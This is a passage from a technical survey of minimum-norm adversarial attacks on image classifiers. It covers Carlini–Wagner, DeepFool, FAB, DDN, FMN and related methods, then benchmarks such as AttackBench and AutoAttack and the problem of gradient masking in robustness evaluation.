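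The constant c is the most squared length the attack will add to lower g by one unit. On the ellipse, setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best perturbation is (c/(1 − c), 0.8c/(1 − 4c)) as long as the decision has not changed. The table also shows what happens if f is g without the cut-off at zero.

| c | Length of δ with the cut-off | Length of δ without it | Decision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
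| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | no |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | no |
| 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.56 | no |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.84 | yes |
| 0.24 | 0.63 | 4.81 | yes |

The decision changes at c ≈ 0.187. Without the cut-off, a slightly larger c sends the perturbation far past the boundary, and when c is 0.25 or more, its length has no limit.

Unlike a budget of 0.5, c = 0.15 means different things for different networks. Multiplying all the logits by ten would lower the critical value of c to 0.0187 without moving the decision boundary. The best c also varies between inputs. When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST digits, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. The attack therefore has to search for c separately for each input, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure.

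In the table, every c above the critical value gives the right answer because the lengths are exact minima, which gradient descent rarely finds. Carlini and Wagner explain that when c is large, the first steps follow the direction that reduces f fastest, regardless of length, so the descent ends at a worse point. On MNIST, their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations got longer. They chose the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting length was within 5% of the shortest that any c produced, and in 98% it was within 30%. To compare different versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each.

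The choice of f also affects how small the perturbation is and how often the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes. Cross-entropy gave an average length of 4.35 and the version based on logits 3.47, and both always succeeded. A loss based directly on the target's probability succeeded only 55% of the time, which they attribute to the softmax. Between an image and its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For one of the losses built on softmax probabilities, they measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the descent is therefore about half a million times too large by the end.

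Very large logits can also make the gradient of the cross-entropy round to zero, as in the CIFAR-10 network on which PGD was ineffective. Defensive distillation, a training method intended to protect against adversarial examples, made one network's logits about 80 times larger. The L-BFGS attack made no progress on distilled networks until Carlini and Wagner gave it their logit-based loss.

An attack must also keep the pixels within their valid range. Clipping them after each step can disrupt an optimiser that uses momentum, because the next step starts from a different point than the one the optimiser computed. Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping by writing each perturbed pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimising over w. Real images also have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, and Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were so small that rounding to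 these values could undo the misclassification. When it did, they restored the misclassification by changing one pixel value at a time.

Under ℓ∞, adding the norm to the loss works badly. The norm's gradient acts only on the largest entry of the perturbation, so descent shrinks that entry while the next-largest grows, and then the two swap places. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry that exceeds a cap. The cap starts at 1, and they multiply it by 0.9 each time the attack gets all the entries under it, stopping when it no longer can.

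### Linearising the boundary

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, has no constant to search for. It uses the exact formula for linear objectives and applies it repeatedly. With two classes and τ = 0, each step moves the current point z to

z − g(z) ∇g(z) / ‖∇g(z)‖².

If g were linear, this step would reach the nearest point on the boundary. Since g usually isn't, DeepFool recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats the step until the decision changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this procedure is Newton's method for finding a zero of g.

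With many classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class as in the linear case, but uses the gradients of the logits at z instead of the weight vectors. It then steps towards the boundary with the smallest estimated distance. The nearest rival class can change from one step to the next. DeepFool also handles other norms as in the linear case. The steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

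Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. In the ellipse example, it both overshoots the boundary and moves in the wrong direction. At (1, 0.2) the gradient has length 2.56, so the first step has length 2.84/2.56 = 1.11 and lands at about (1.87, 0.89), where g is −2.67. DeepFool stops there because the decision has changed, but its perturbation has length 1.11 (before the factor of 1.02), while the true distance to the boundary is 0.632. It overshoots because g falls increasingly fast along the step. A search back along the same line would find the boundary at 0.697, which is still 10% too far because the line does not point toward the nearest point on the ellipse.

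The perturbation leading to the nearest boundary point must be perpendicular to the boundary, since otherwise sliding along the boundary would shorten it. This property can serve as a test, though the condition is more complicated at corners of the boundary or at the edge of the pixel range. DeepFool doesn't enforce this condition. Each step heads for the boundary nearest to the current point, and steps after the first don't use the original input.

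In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) checked on CIFAR-10 whether DeepFool's perturbations overshoot the decision boundary and whether they are perpendicular to it. When they scaled the perturbations down, the share of fooled images dropped sharply only at about 0.9 of the full length, so many perturbations were roughly 10% longer than their direction required. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed point, which would be 1 for a perpendicular perturbation. It averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 (an angle of 82 degrees) and 0.21 on two larger ones. Some of that angle may come from the overshoot, because the gradient can turn between the boundary and a point beyond it.

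The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, brings the original input back into every step. It linearises the boundary at the current point z, as DeepFool does, and then finds two points on the linearised boundary, P(z), the one nearest to z, and P(x), the one nearest to the original input x. The next point is a mixture:

(1 − α) P(z) + α P(x).

The weight α is the distance from z to the linearised boundary divided by the sum of the distances from z and x to that boundary, with a cap that is commonly 0.1. α is small when z is close to the boundary, because the linearisation is more accurate near z than near x.

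FAB differs from DeepFool in several other ways:

- DeepFool projects onto the linearised boundary and then clips the pixels, which can move the point off that boundary again. FAB computes the nearest point that satisfies both conditions, at about the cost of sorting the pixels. If no such point exists, it goes to the corner of the pixel range closest to the linearised boundary.
- Each step can go slightly past the linearised boundary, which helps the attack reach a misclassified point sooner.
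- After reaching a misclassified point, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards x and continues from there. DeepFool would stop.
- At the end, it refines the best result by interpolation. If the margin is 3 at x and −1 at the adversarial example, FAB tries the point three quarters of the way along the line between them, and repeats this twice more with the updated endpoints.

On the ellipse, FAB's first step is the same as DeepFool's, because z and x coincide. FAB then moves back to (1.78, 0.82) and linearises there. On the new linearised boundary, the point nearest to z lies 0.773 from x, and the point nearest to x lies 0.668 from x. With α capped at 0.1, the next point lies 0.754 from x, already far closer than DeepFool's 1.11.

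Croce and Hein also prove that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves FAB's result unchanged. Its steps use only ratios of logit gaps to gradients, so FAB needs no step size tuned to a network's scale. FAB can also restart from a random point half as far from the original input as the best adversarial example so far, to explore more of the boundary.

SuperDeepFool corrects the angle directly. After DeepFool has reached a misclassified point x + δ, it computes the gradient n there and replaces δ with its projection onto n:

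δ ← (δ·n / ‖n‖²) n.

The projection discards the part of δ that runs parallel to the boundary, so it never makes δ longer. If the result falls short of the boundary, DeepFool runs again from the new point, followed by another projection. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried other schedules, including three projections in a row, but a single projection after each complete DeepFool run gave the smallest perturbations. They suspect that repeated projections undo the progress towards the boundary. With one projection per run, the cosines on the two larger networks rose from 0.14 to 0.72 and from 0.21 to 0.80.

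On the ellipse, one projection changes the DeepFool perturbation from (0.87, 0.69) to (0.47, 0.90). At length 1.01 it is still past the boundary, so the algorithm stops. Its direction is now almost right, and a line search back towards x would find the boundary at a distance of 0.635, within half a percent of the true distance. In a single run, the projection mostly corrects the angle, so a final line search would still be worthwhile where g curves this strongly.

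### Following the boundary inwards

The attacks described so far start at or near the original input x and move outwards. The Brendel–Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), starts from an input that the network already assigns to a different class, such as a photograph of another object. A binary search on the line between this input and x finds a point close to the decision boundary. The attack then follows the boundary towards x.

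At each step it uses the gradient to approximate the boundary near the current point z, and then chooses the step s that brings z + s as close to x as possible under three conditions:

- z + s lies on the approximated boundary.
- s is no longer than a set radius, within which the approximation should be reliable (optimisers call this a trust region).
- Every pixel stays in its allowed range.

Working near the boundary helps because gradients there are more likely to be informative than at the original input, where the softmax may be saturated. The attack has only one setting to tune, the radius of the trust region, and needs no constant like c. The same method works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because the norm appears only in the small optimisation problem at each step.

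Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, object that solving such a problem at every step takes a relatively large amount of computation, a criticism they also make of FAB. They also object that the attack needs a misclassified input to start. The choice of that input can affect the result, since different starting images may lead to different parts of the boundary. In their tests, they ran the attack from three starting images and kept the closest result.

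### Letting the radius adapt

Rony and colleagues found a way to use the steps of a fixed-budget attack without fixing the budget. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), changes the radius ε after every gradient step. It works under ℓ2, and each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current point, scale it to length α, and add it to δ.
2. If the current point was misclassified, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
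3. Rescale δ so that its length is exactly ε, and clip the pixels to their allowed range.

At the end, DDN returns the shortest misclassified perturbation it has seen. Step 1 sets the direction of δ, and steps 2 and 3 set its length, hence the name. DDN doesn't trade the loss off against the norm, so it needs no c. Step 1 rescales the gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't matter unless it is zero. The step length α starts at 1 and falls to 0.01.

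Rony and colleagues derived the default γ of 0.05 from the pixel format. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image alters one pixel value by 1/255. Shrinking a radius of 1 to roughly that size in 100 iterations requires γ ≈ 0.05, since (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006.

Suppose the attack has already found the best direction, in which the boundary is at a distance of 0.9, and the first radius it tests is 1.0:

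| Radius tested | Decision changed? | Next factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | yes | 0.95 |
| 0.950 | yes | 0.95 |
| 0.9025 | yes | 0.95 |
| 0.857 | no | 1.05 |
| 0.900 | yes | 0.95 |
| 0.855 | no | 1.05 |

(The published algorithm tests the unperturbed input first and so raises the radius to 1.05 before its first real test. It then reaches the same 0.900 one test sooner.)

The fifth radius, 0.90024, is a very good estimate, but partly by luck. The radii after 0.855 are 0.898 (no), 0.943 (yes), 0.896 (no) and 0.941 (yes). The radius continues to change by about 5% at each step, and because 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, a step down and a step up together lower it by only 0.25%. None of the 40 tests after the fifth improves on 0.90024. With a less lucky starting radius, DDN would have to close the remaining gap at 0.25% per pair of steps.

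The Fast Minimum-norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, reduces γ along a cosine curve from a starting value such as 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001. Large early changes quickly bring the radius near the right value, and smaller changes later let it settle. In the example, once γ has fallen to 0.001, the radius stays between about 0.899 and 0.901, so nearly every gradient step refines the direction at close to the right distance. When FMN shrinks the radius, it also caps it at the size of the shortest successful perturbation found so far.

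Pintor and colleagues changed DDN in other respects:

- FMN needs no initial radius. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it sets ε to the current length of δ plus the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. For the ellipse this gives 1.11 at the start, the same as DeepFool's first step.
- It uses the logit margin in place of cross-entropy, because the margin suffers less from saturation.
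- It shortens δ only when δ is longer than ε, whereas DDN always stretches or shrinks it to exactly ε. Forced rescaling causes trouble under other norms, especially sparse ones, because it limits how the attack can explore nearby perturbations.
- It can start from a misclassified input, after ten steps of binary search towards x.

With these changes FMN works for all four norms, with only the projection differing between them. For ℓ∞ the projection clips each entry, for ℓ2 it rescales δ, and for ℓ0 it keeps the ε largest entries and sets the rest to zero. FMN's results can still depend on settings such as the first and last values of its two step sizes. A later extension, HO-FMN, makes the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable and uses automatic hyperparameter optimisation to choose a combination for the network under attack.

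In 2026, Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD in the same way. They call the result APGD_min. Bisection with APGD is also called APGD_min, but their version does the whole search in a single run. It keeps APGD's update and uses FMN's first estimate of the radius, its rule for shrinking and growing the radius, and its cosine decay. After a success, the radius shrinks towards the length of the best perturbation so far.

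APGD sets its step size relative to the radius, so APGD_min multiplies both by the same factor. At a checkpoint that calls for smaller steps, APGD_min halves the step size and returns to the closest adversarial example found so far, whereas the original APGD returns to the point with the highest loss. The ℓ1 version also takes sparse steps, which change only some of the pixels, and uses no momentum. It inherits both features from an ℓ1 variant of APGD.

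### Adjusting the multiplier during the run

A Carlini–Wagner attack has to restart for every new value of c. Methods based on Lagrange multipliers adjust the corresponding constant, λ, while the attack is running. In the simplest version, two updates alternate:

- δ takes a gradient step that lowers ‖δ‖² + λ g(x + δ).
- λ changes by a small multiple of g(x + δ) − τ, but never falls below zero.

While the decision is unchanged, g is above τ, so λ rises and the attack puts more weight on changing the decision. Once g falls below τ, λ shrinks and reducing the norm moves the perturbed input back towards x. If the attack converges to a nonzero δ, the perturbed input lies on the boundary. On the ellipse, λ would settle at 0.187, the critical value that a search over c must find by trial and error.

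The simple version may not converge. Starting from (1, 0) instead of (1, 0.2), the right value of λ is 1/4. At this value, ‖δ‖² + λg no longer depends on the second entry of δ, so minimizing it does not keep δ at a nearest boundary point. If λ is slightly lower, δ returns to the axis, and if it is slightly higher, δ moves away from the axis without limit. An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the distance between g and τ, such as (g − τ)². In this example, the penalty is smallest on the ellipse, and the sum is smallest exactly at the two nearest boundary points.

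ALMA applies the augmented Lagrangian method to adversarial examples, updating both the perturbation and its multiplier in a single run. It still needs a fixed number of iterations, and stopping too early can leave the perturbation much larger than necessary. On one robust MNIST network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that cutting ALMA from 1,000 iterations to 100 made its median perturbation four times larger.

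PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) updates δ and the multiplier together, which is the "primal-dual" part of its name. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the classification term only, then applies a separate proximal step that accounts for the norm exactly. The proximal step helps with norms that have kinks or jumps. For ℓ1, it moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. With an amount of 0.1, the perturbation (0.5, −0.05, 0.2) becomes (0.4, 0, 0.1). Small entries therefore become exactly zero, which rarely happens with ordinary gradient steps. Scionis and colleagues list a version of PDPGD for each of the four norms, along with PDGD, a related attack for ℓ2 that leaves out the proximal step.

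### Counting changed pixels

The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels change, so it has no useful gradient. Changing a pixel by 0.3 or by 0.4 adds one to the count, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists, and the count jumps when a pixel's change becomes nonzero. Attacks handle this in different ways.

Carlini and Wagner use their ℓ2 attack to shrink the set of pixels that may change, one pixel at a time. After each successful attack, they multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed. They reset the pixel with the smallest estimate to its original value, keep it fixed, and attack again from the previous solution. When the attack fails, the answer is the set of pixels that could still change in the last successful run. JSMA, an older attack, starts with an empty set and adds pixels to it. Neither method guarantees the smallest possible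 set, because an early choice can rule out a better combination later.

For ℓ0, PDPGD normally uses hard thresholding, which sets small entries to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With a threshold of 0.1, (0.5, −0.05, 0.2) becomes (0.5, 0, 0.2). To get sparser perturbations, Scionis and colleagues replaced hard thresholding with an operation derived from the ℓ2/3 norm, a smoother approximation of the number of nonzero entries.

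σ-zero replaces the count itself with a smooth function:

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive constant. An entry of zero contributes nothing, and an entry much larger than √σ contributes almost 1. With σ = 0.001, entries of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 contribute 0.996, 0.909 and 0.091. A smaller σ brings the sum closer to the true count but makes the gradient more abrupt.

The attack minimises a logit-based loss plus this sum divided by the number of pixels. The gradient of the sum is largest for entries that are small but not zero, and it nearly vanishes for large ones. This suits ℓ0, because setting a small entry to zero lowers the count, while shrinking a large one does not. An ℓ1 penalty would have a gradient of the same size for every nonzero entry.

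Minimizing the smooth sum alone seldom makes an entry exactly zero, so after each step σ-zero also sets all entries below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold when the current point is misclassified, which zeroes more entries, and lowers it otherwise. DDN uses the same feedback to adjust its radius.

### The attacks side by side

| Attack | Norms | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | ℓ2 | Minimises c times the norm plus a loss, and searches over c |
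| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Minimises a measure of size plus c times a logit loss, and searches over c |
| DeepFool | ℓ2, ℓ∞ and other ℓp | Steps repeatedly to the linearised boundary |
| FAB | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Steps to the linearised boundary with a pull towards the original input |
| SuperDeepFool | ℓ2 (also adapted to ℓ∞) | Runs DeepFool, then projects the perturbation onto the gradient |
| Brendel–Bethge | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Follows the boundary inwards from a misclassified input |
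| DDN | ℓ2 | Shrinks or grows the radius by a fixed factor after each step |
| FMN | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Shrinks or grows the radius by a decaying factor |
| HO-FMN | ℓ∞ | Tunes FMN's components automatically |
| APGD_min | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Combines APGD's updates with an adaptive radius |
| ALMA | ℓ1, ℓ2 | Adjusts a multiplier during the run, with an extra penalty for stability |
| PDPGD | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Adjusts a multiplier and handles the norm in a separate proximal step |
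| σ-zero | ℓ0 | Minimises a smooth count of changed entries and deletes small ones |

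## How close do attacks come to the true smallest perturbation?

Each of these attacks gives an upper bound on r*, but the bound alone does not show how far above r* it lies. On very small networks, researchers can check by computing r* exactly. Nobody can do this on large networks, so researchers compare each attack's result with the smallest perturbation found by a set of many attacks.

### Exact distances on a small network

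In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST were from the true minimum. Verifiers at the time could handle only a few hundred neurons, so the team used a network with three layers of 24 neurons, which still classified 97% of digits correctly. They took ten digits and targeted each of the nine other classes for each digit, for 90 cases in total. In each case, they used the attack to find an adversarial example, then used the verifier Reluplex to locate the true smallest distance to within 0.001 by bisection. They ran these tests under two norms, and also on a second, adversarially trained copy of the network.

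| Network | Norm | Cases solved | Mean attack distance | Mean exact distance | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the gaps of individual cases, so it differs from the gap between the two means. The second row covers only six solved cases, too few to conclude much. The solved cases may also be the easier ones. On the standard network under ℓ∞, the mean attack distance was 0.042 in the 38 solved cases but 0.063 over all 90, and the gap is unknown in the cases where Reluplex ran out of time.

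In many cases the error was much larger than the averages, with the exact distance 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a small step towards the exact solution, gradient descent reached it. Random first steps did not help much.

If the attack did badly on a digit for one target class, it often did badly for the others too. For one image of a 9, the exact distances were between 21% and 47% shorter than the attack's. Since r* is the shortest of the nine targeted distances, an attack that overestimates all nine also overestimates r*.

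Exact distances also show whether a defence has moved the decision boundary or only made the attack less effective. In the 35 cases that Reluplex solved for both networks under ℓ∞, adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's average error was about the same on both networks (12% and 11%), so in this comparison the attack alone would have given nearly the same estimate of the improvement. Adversarial training reduced the exact distance in seven of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average.

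*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) later compared the distances found by a pool of attacks with exact distances on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found a strong linear correlation. Adding attacks to the pool made the exact distance more predictable, with diminishing returns. A fitted line could therefore be used to correct an attack's overestimates, but the corrected distance would be a statistical estimate and no longer a guaranteed upper bound on r*. The adversarial examples from this work are public as the UG100 dataset, which researchers can use to compare new attacks with known optimal distances.

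### Comparing attacks without the exact answer

For a large network, researchers can run many attacks on each input and keep the shortest successful perturbation. Its length is only an upper bound on r*, but it is the tightest one they have. Scionis and colleagues call the collection of these lengths the attack frontier.

Comparing attacks over a whole test set takes a little more machinery. Let d(x) be the distance an attack found for input x, with d(x) = 0 if the network misclassifies x to begin with. The robustness–perturbation curve is

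ρ(ε) = the share of inputs with d(x) > ε.

The curve of accuracy against perturbation budget ε starts at the ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as ε grows. A stronger attack gives a lower curve, and the true curve, which a perfect attack would give, lies on or below every measured one.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number. The integral runs from 0 to ε₀, the smallest budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. An input at distance d adds to the height of the curve at every budget up to d, so the area is simply the mean distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The optimality index then compares an attack with the frontier:

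index = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area for the frontier).

An attack that matches the frontier on every input scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. Suppose two attacks, A and B, find these distances on four correctly classified inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Area (ε₀ = 0.8) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.93 |
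| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.86 |
| Frontier | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.450 | 1 |

Neither attack reaches 1, because each is best on some inputs and not on others.

The same percentage error in distance can give different index scores, depending on the ratio of the frontier's mean distance to ε₀, so the index does not measure percentage error. An attack whose area is 10% too large scores 0.975 if the frontier's mean distance is a fifth of ε₀, but 0.6 if that distance is four fifths of ε₀. A few very robust inputs raise ε₀ and can make every attack look nearly optimal.

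### AttackBench

Papers that propose attacks usually report that the new attack beats the old ones, but they use different networks, code and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 attacks under equal conditions. The team collected 102 implementations from six software libraries and from the attacks' original authors, ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks, and then ran a shorter list on four ImageNet networks.

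Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries per input, where a query is one forward pass (computing the outputs) or one backward pass (computing a gradient), so it could take about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark wraps each network in a program that counts queries and stores the closest adversarial example the attack finds, even if the attack later returns a worse one. Once the queries run out, the wrapper outputs the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can't make any more progress.

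Fixed-budget attacks do not produce distances by themselves, so Cinà and colleagues ran them with bisection over budgets. Ten runs shared the 2,000 queries.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 (index, %) | Best on ImageNet (index, %) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero (98.4) | σ-zero (99.8) |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD (93.2) | APGD (98.0) |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD (92.9) | DDN (98.6) |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD (97.6) | targeted APGD (99.2) |

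Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. The table results for targeted and ordinary APGD show that bisection over budgets competes well with attacks designed to minimise the norm, despite the ways it can fail. But bisection can be slow. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, for example, APGD took three times as long as PDPGD and scored less than one point higher.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient, as DDN does, and that none of the top-ranked ones keeps a fixed step size. DeepFool ranked near the bottom, scoring 40.6% or less under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, as expected of an attack that stops at its first misclassified point. Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack found an adversarial example for only 38% of the CIFAR-10 images. The perturbation could be any size, so a working attack should succeed on all of them.

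The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version makes five random starts at each perturbation budget by default, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. Under ℓ2 on ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9%. The original code used the cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used the DLR loss.

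Cinà and colleagues also list five programming errors:

- The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes unless every starting point is misclassified.
- DeepFool in the library TorchAttacks crashes on certain class labels.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes under ℓ1, because the code for that norm is missing.
- JSMA in ART has no untargeted version.
- FMN in Foolbox can crash under ℓ0 during the projection.

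Unlike a crash, a default setting that weakens an attack can go unnoticed and make a network look more robust than it is. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise auditing an implementation before relying on it, particularly for safety or regulatory purposes.

### AutoAttack and ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, which suggests combining several. AutoAttack, the ensemble by Croce and Hein, has been the usual choice since 2020. It runs four attacks at one fixed budget:

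- APGD with cross-entropy,
- APGD with the DLR loss,
- FAB, and
- Square Attack, a black-box attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein mix different attacks because some networks defeat one attack completely but not the others, and because attacks with similar overall success rates often succeed on different inputs. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so different groups can compare their results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covers more than 120 networks and shows AutoAttack's figure next to the best known one, since other attacks sometimes do better.

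In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. They used 30 published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and 1,000 images for each. The ensembles drew on seven attacks, including APGD_min, with optional random restarts and targeted runs. They were built greedily, by repeatedly giving queries to whichever attack would raise the average index most per added query. This produced ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each larger one containing the smaller.

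The procedure used only 17 of the defences. On the other 13, which were held out, the average index was within 0.4 percentage points of its value on the 17, so the ensembles had not specialised to particular networks. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the held-out defences. The reference budgets are those normally used for AutoAttack, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Matches or beats AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matches or beats it at the reference budget | Mean robust accuracy at the reference budget, compared with AutoAttack |
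|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The biggest difference was on an ImageNet network under ℓ2, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Under ℓ∞, the norm most research has focused on, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at its own reference budget.

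The whole-curve comparison is less exact than the one at the reference budget. AutoAttack gives one point per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below these lines, AutoAttack looks slightly weaker than it is. This error matters because many of the ℓ∞ margins are only about one to a few tenths of a percentage point of the index.

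The two methods also differ in how many queries they use. AutoAttack used from 192 to 7,006 queries per image at a single perturbation budget, and it used the most on the most robust networks. The ensembles use a fixed number and return the entire curve.

### How the ranking depends on the budget and the norm

Ranking networks at one perturbation budget can mislead because their order may change at other budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, at the reference budget of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against three norms at once kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network is more accurate than the first. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two under ℓ∞.

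To rank defences without picking a budget, they use the area under each defence's curve. They divide it by the area for an imaginary best defence, which on every image has the largest distance that any of the tested networks achieved. The result depends on which networks are in the comparison. It also varies greatly with the norm, as these ranks among the 20 CIFAR-10 networks show:

| Norms used in adversarial training | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
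|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Each row is a single network, so the table doesn't show what training against a given norm does in general. Rankings agree more closely across norms on ImageNet, where the same five defences fill the top half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points that did not show up in single-norm results.

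Measured curves can only fall as attacks improve, so some evaluations can stop early to save computation. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older one's after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues would reject the new one without running the other 8,000. That is sound as long as the 12,000-query ensemble is the agreed test. The older defence's curve is also only an upper bound, so a stronger attack could still lower it.

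### When every attack fails in the same place

An index near 1 means an attack is close to the best of the pool, which may itself be far from r*. In the extreme case of the ellipse objective with input (1, 0), a pool of gradient attacks without random starts would put the frontier at 1, and its best attack would score 100%, although the true radius is 0.816.

Real attacks are more varied than that, but nearly all of them follow gradients outwards from the same image, and Carlini and colleagues found that the errors of one such attack cluster on particular images. Without exact distances, we can't tell how often all the attacks in a pool miss the smallest perturbation for the same image.

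Gradient masking, where a network's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist, makes this much worse. Take the linear objective with w = (3, 4) and g(x) = 2, whose ℓ2 radius is 0.4, and round each input entry to two decimal places before computing g. The radius stays within 0.01 of 0.4, but the objective is now piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists and a gradient attack cannot take a useful step. Every minimum-norm attack fails or returns a distance that is far too large, and adding more gradient attacks to the pool does not help. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool, which contains only gradient attacks, cannot evaluate such defences faithfully.

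Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common masking was. They examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it, in one of three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the network contains a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors. The attacker runs the network normally but, when computing the gradient, replaces the offending step with a smooth approximation. If the step changes its input only slightly, the approximation can be to pretend that it does nothing.
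- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence adds randomness. The attacker averages over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence feeds its output back through a network many times. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

In the rounding example, ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient restores the gradient (3, 4), and the attack works again. With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, at the budgets chosen in the defences' papers. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences without masking, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

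### Detecting masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

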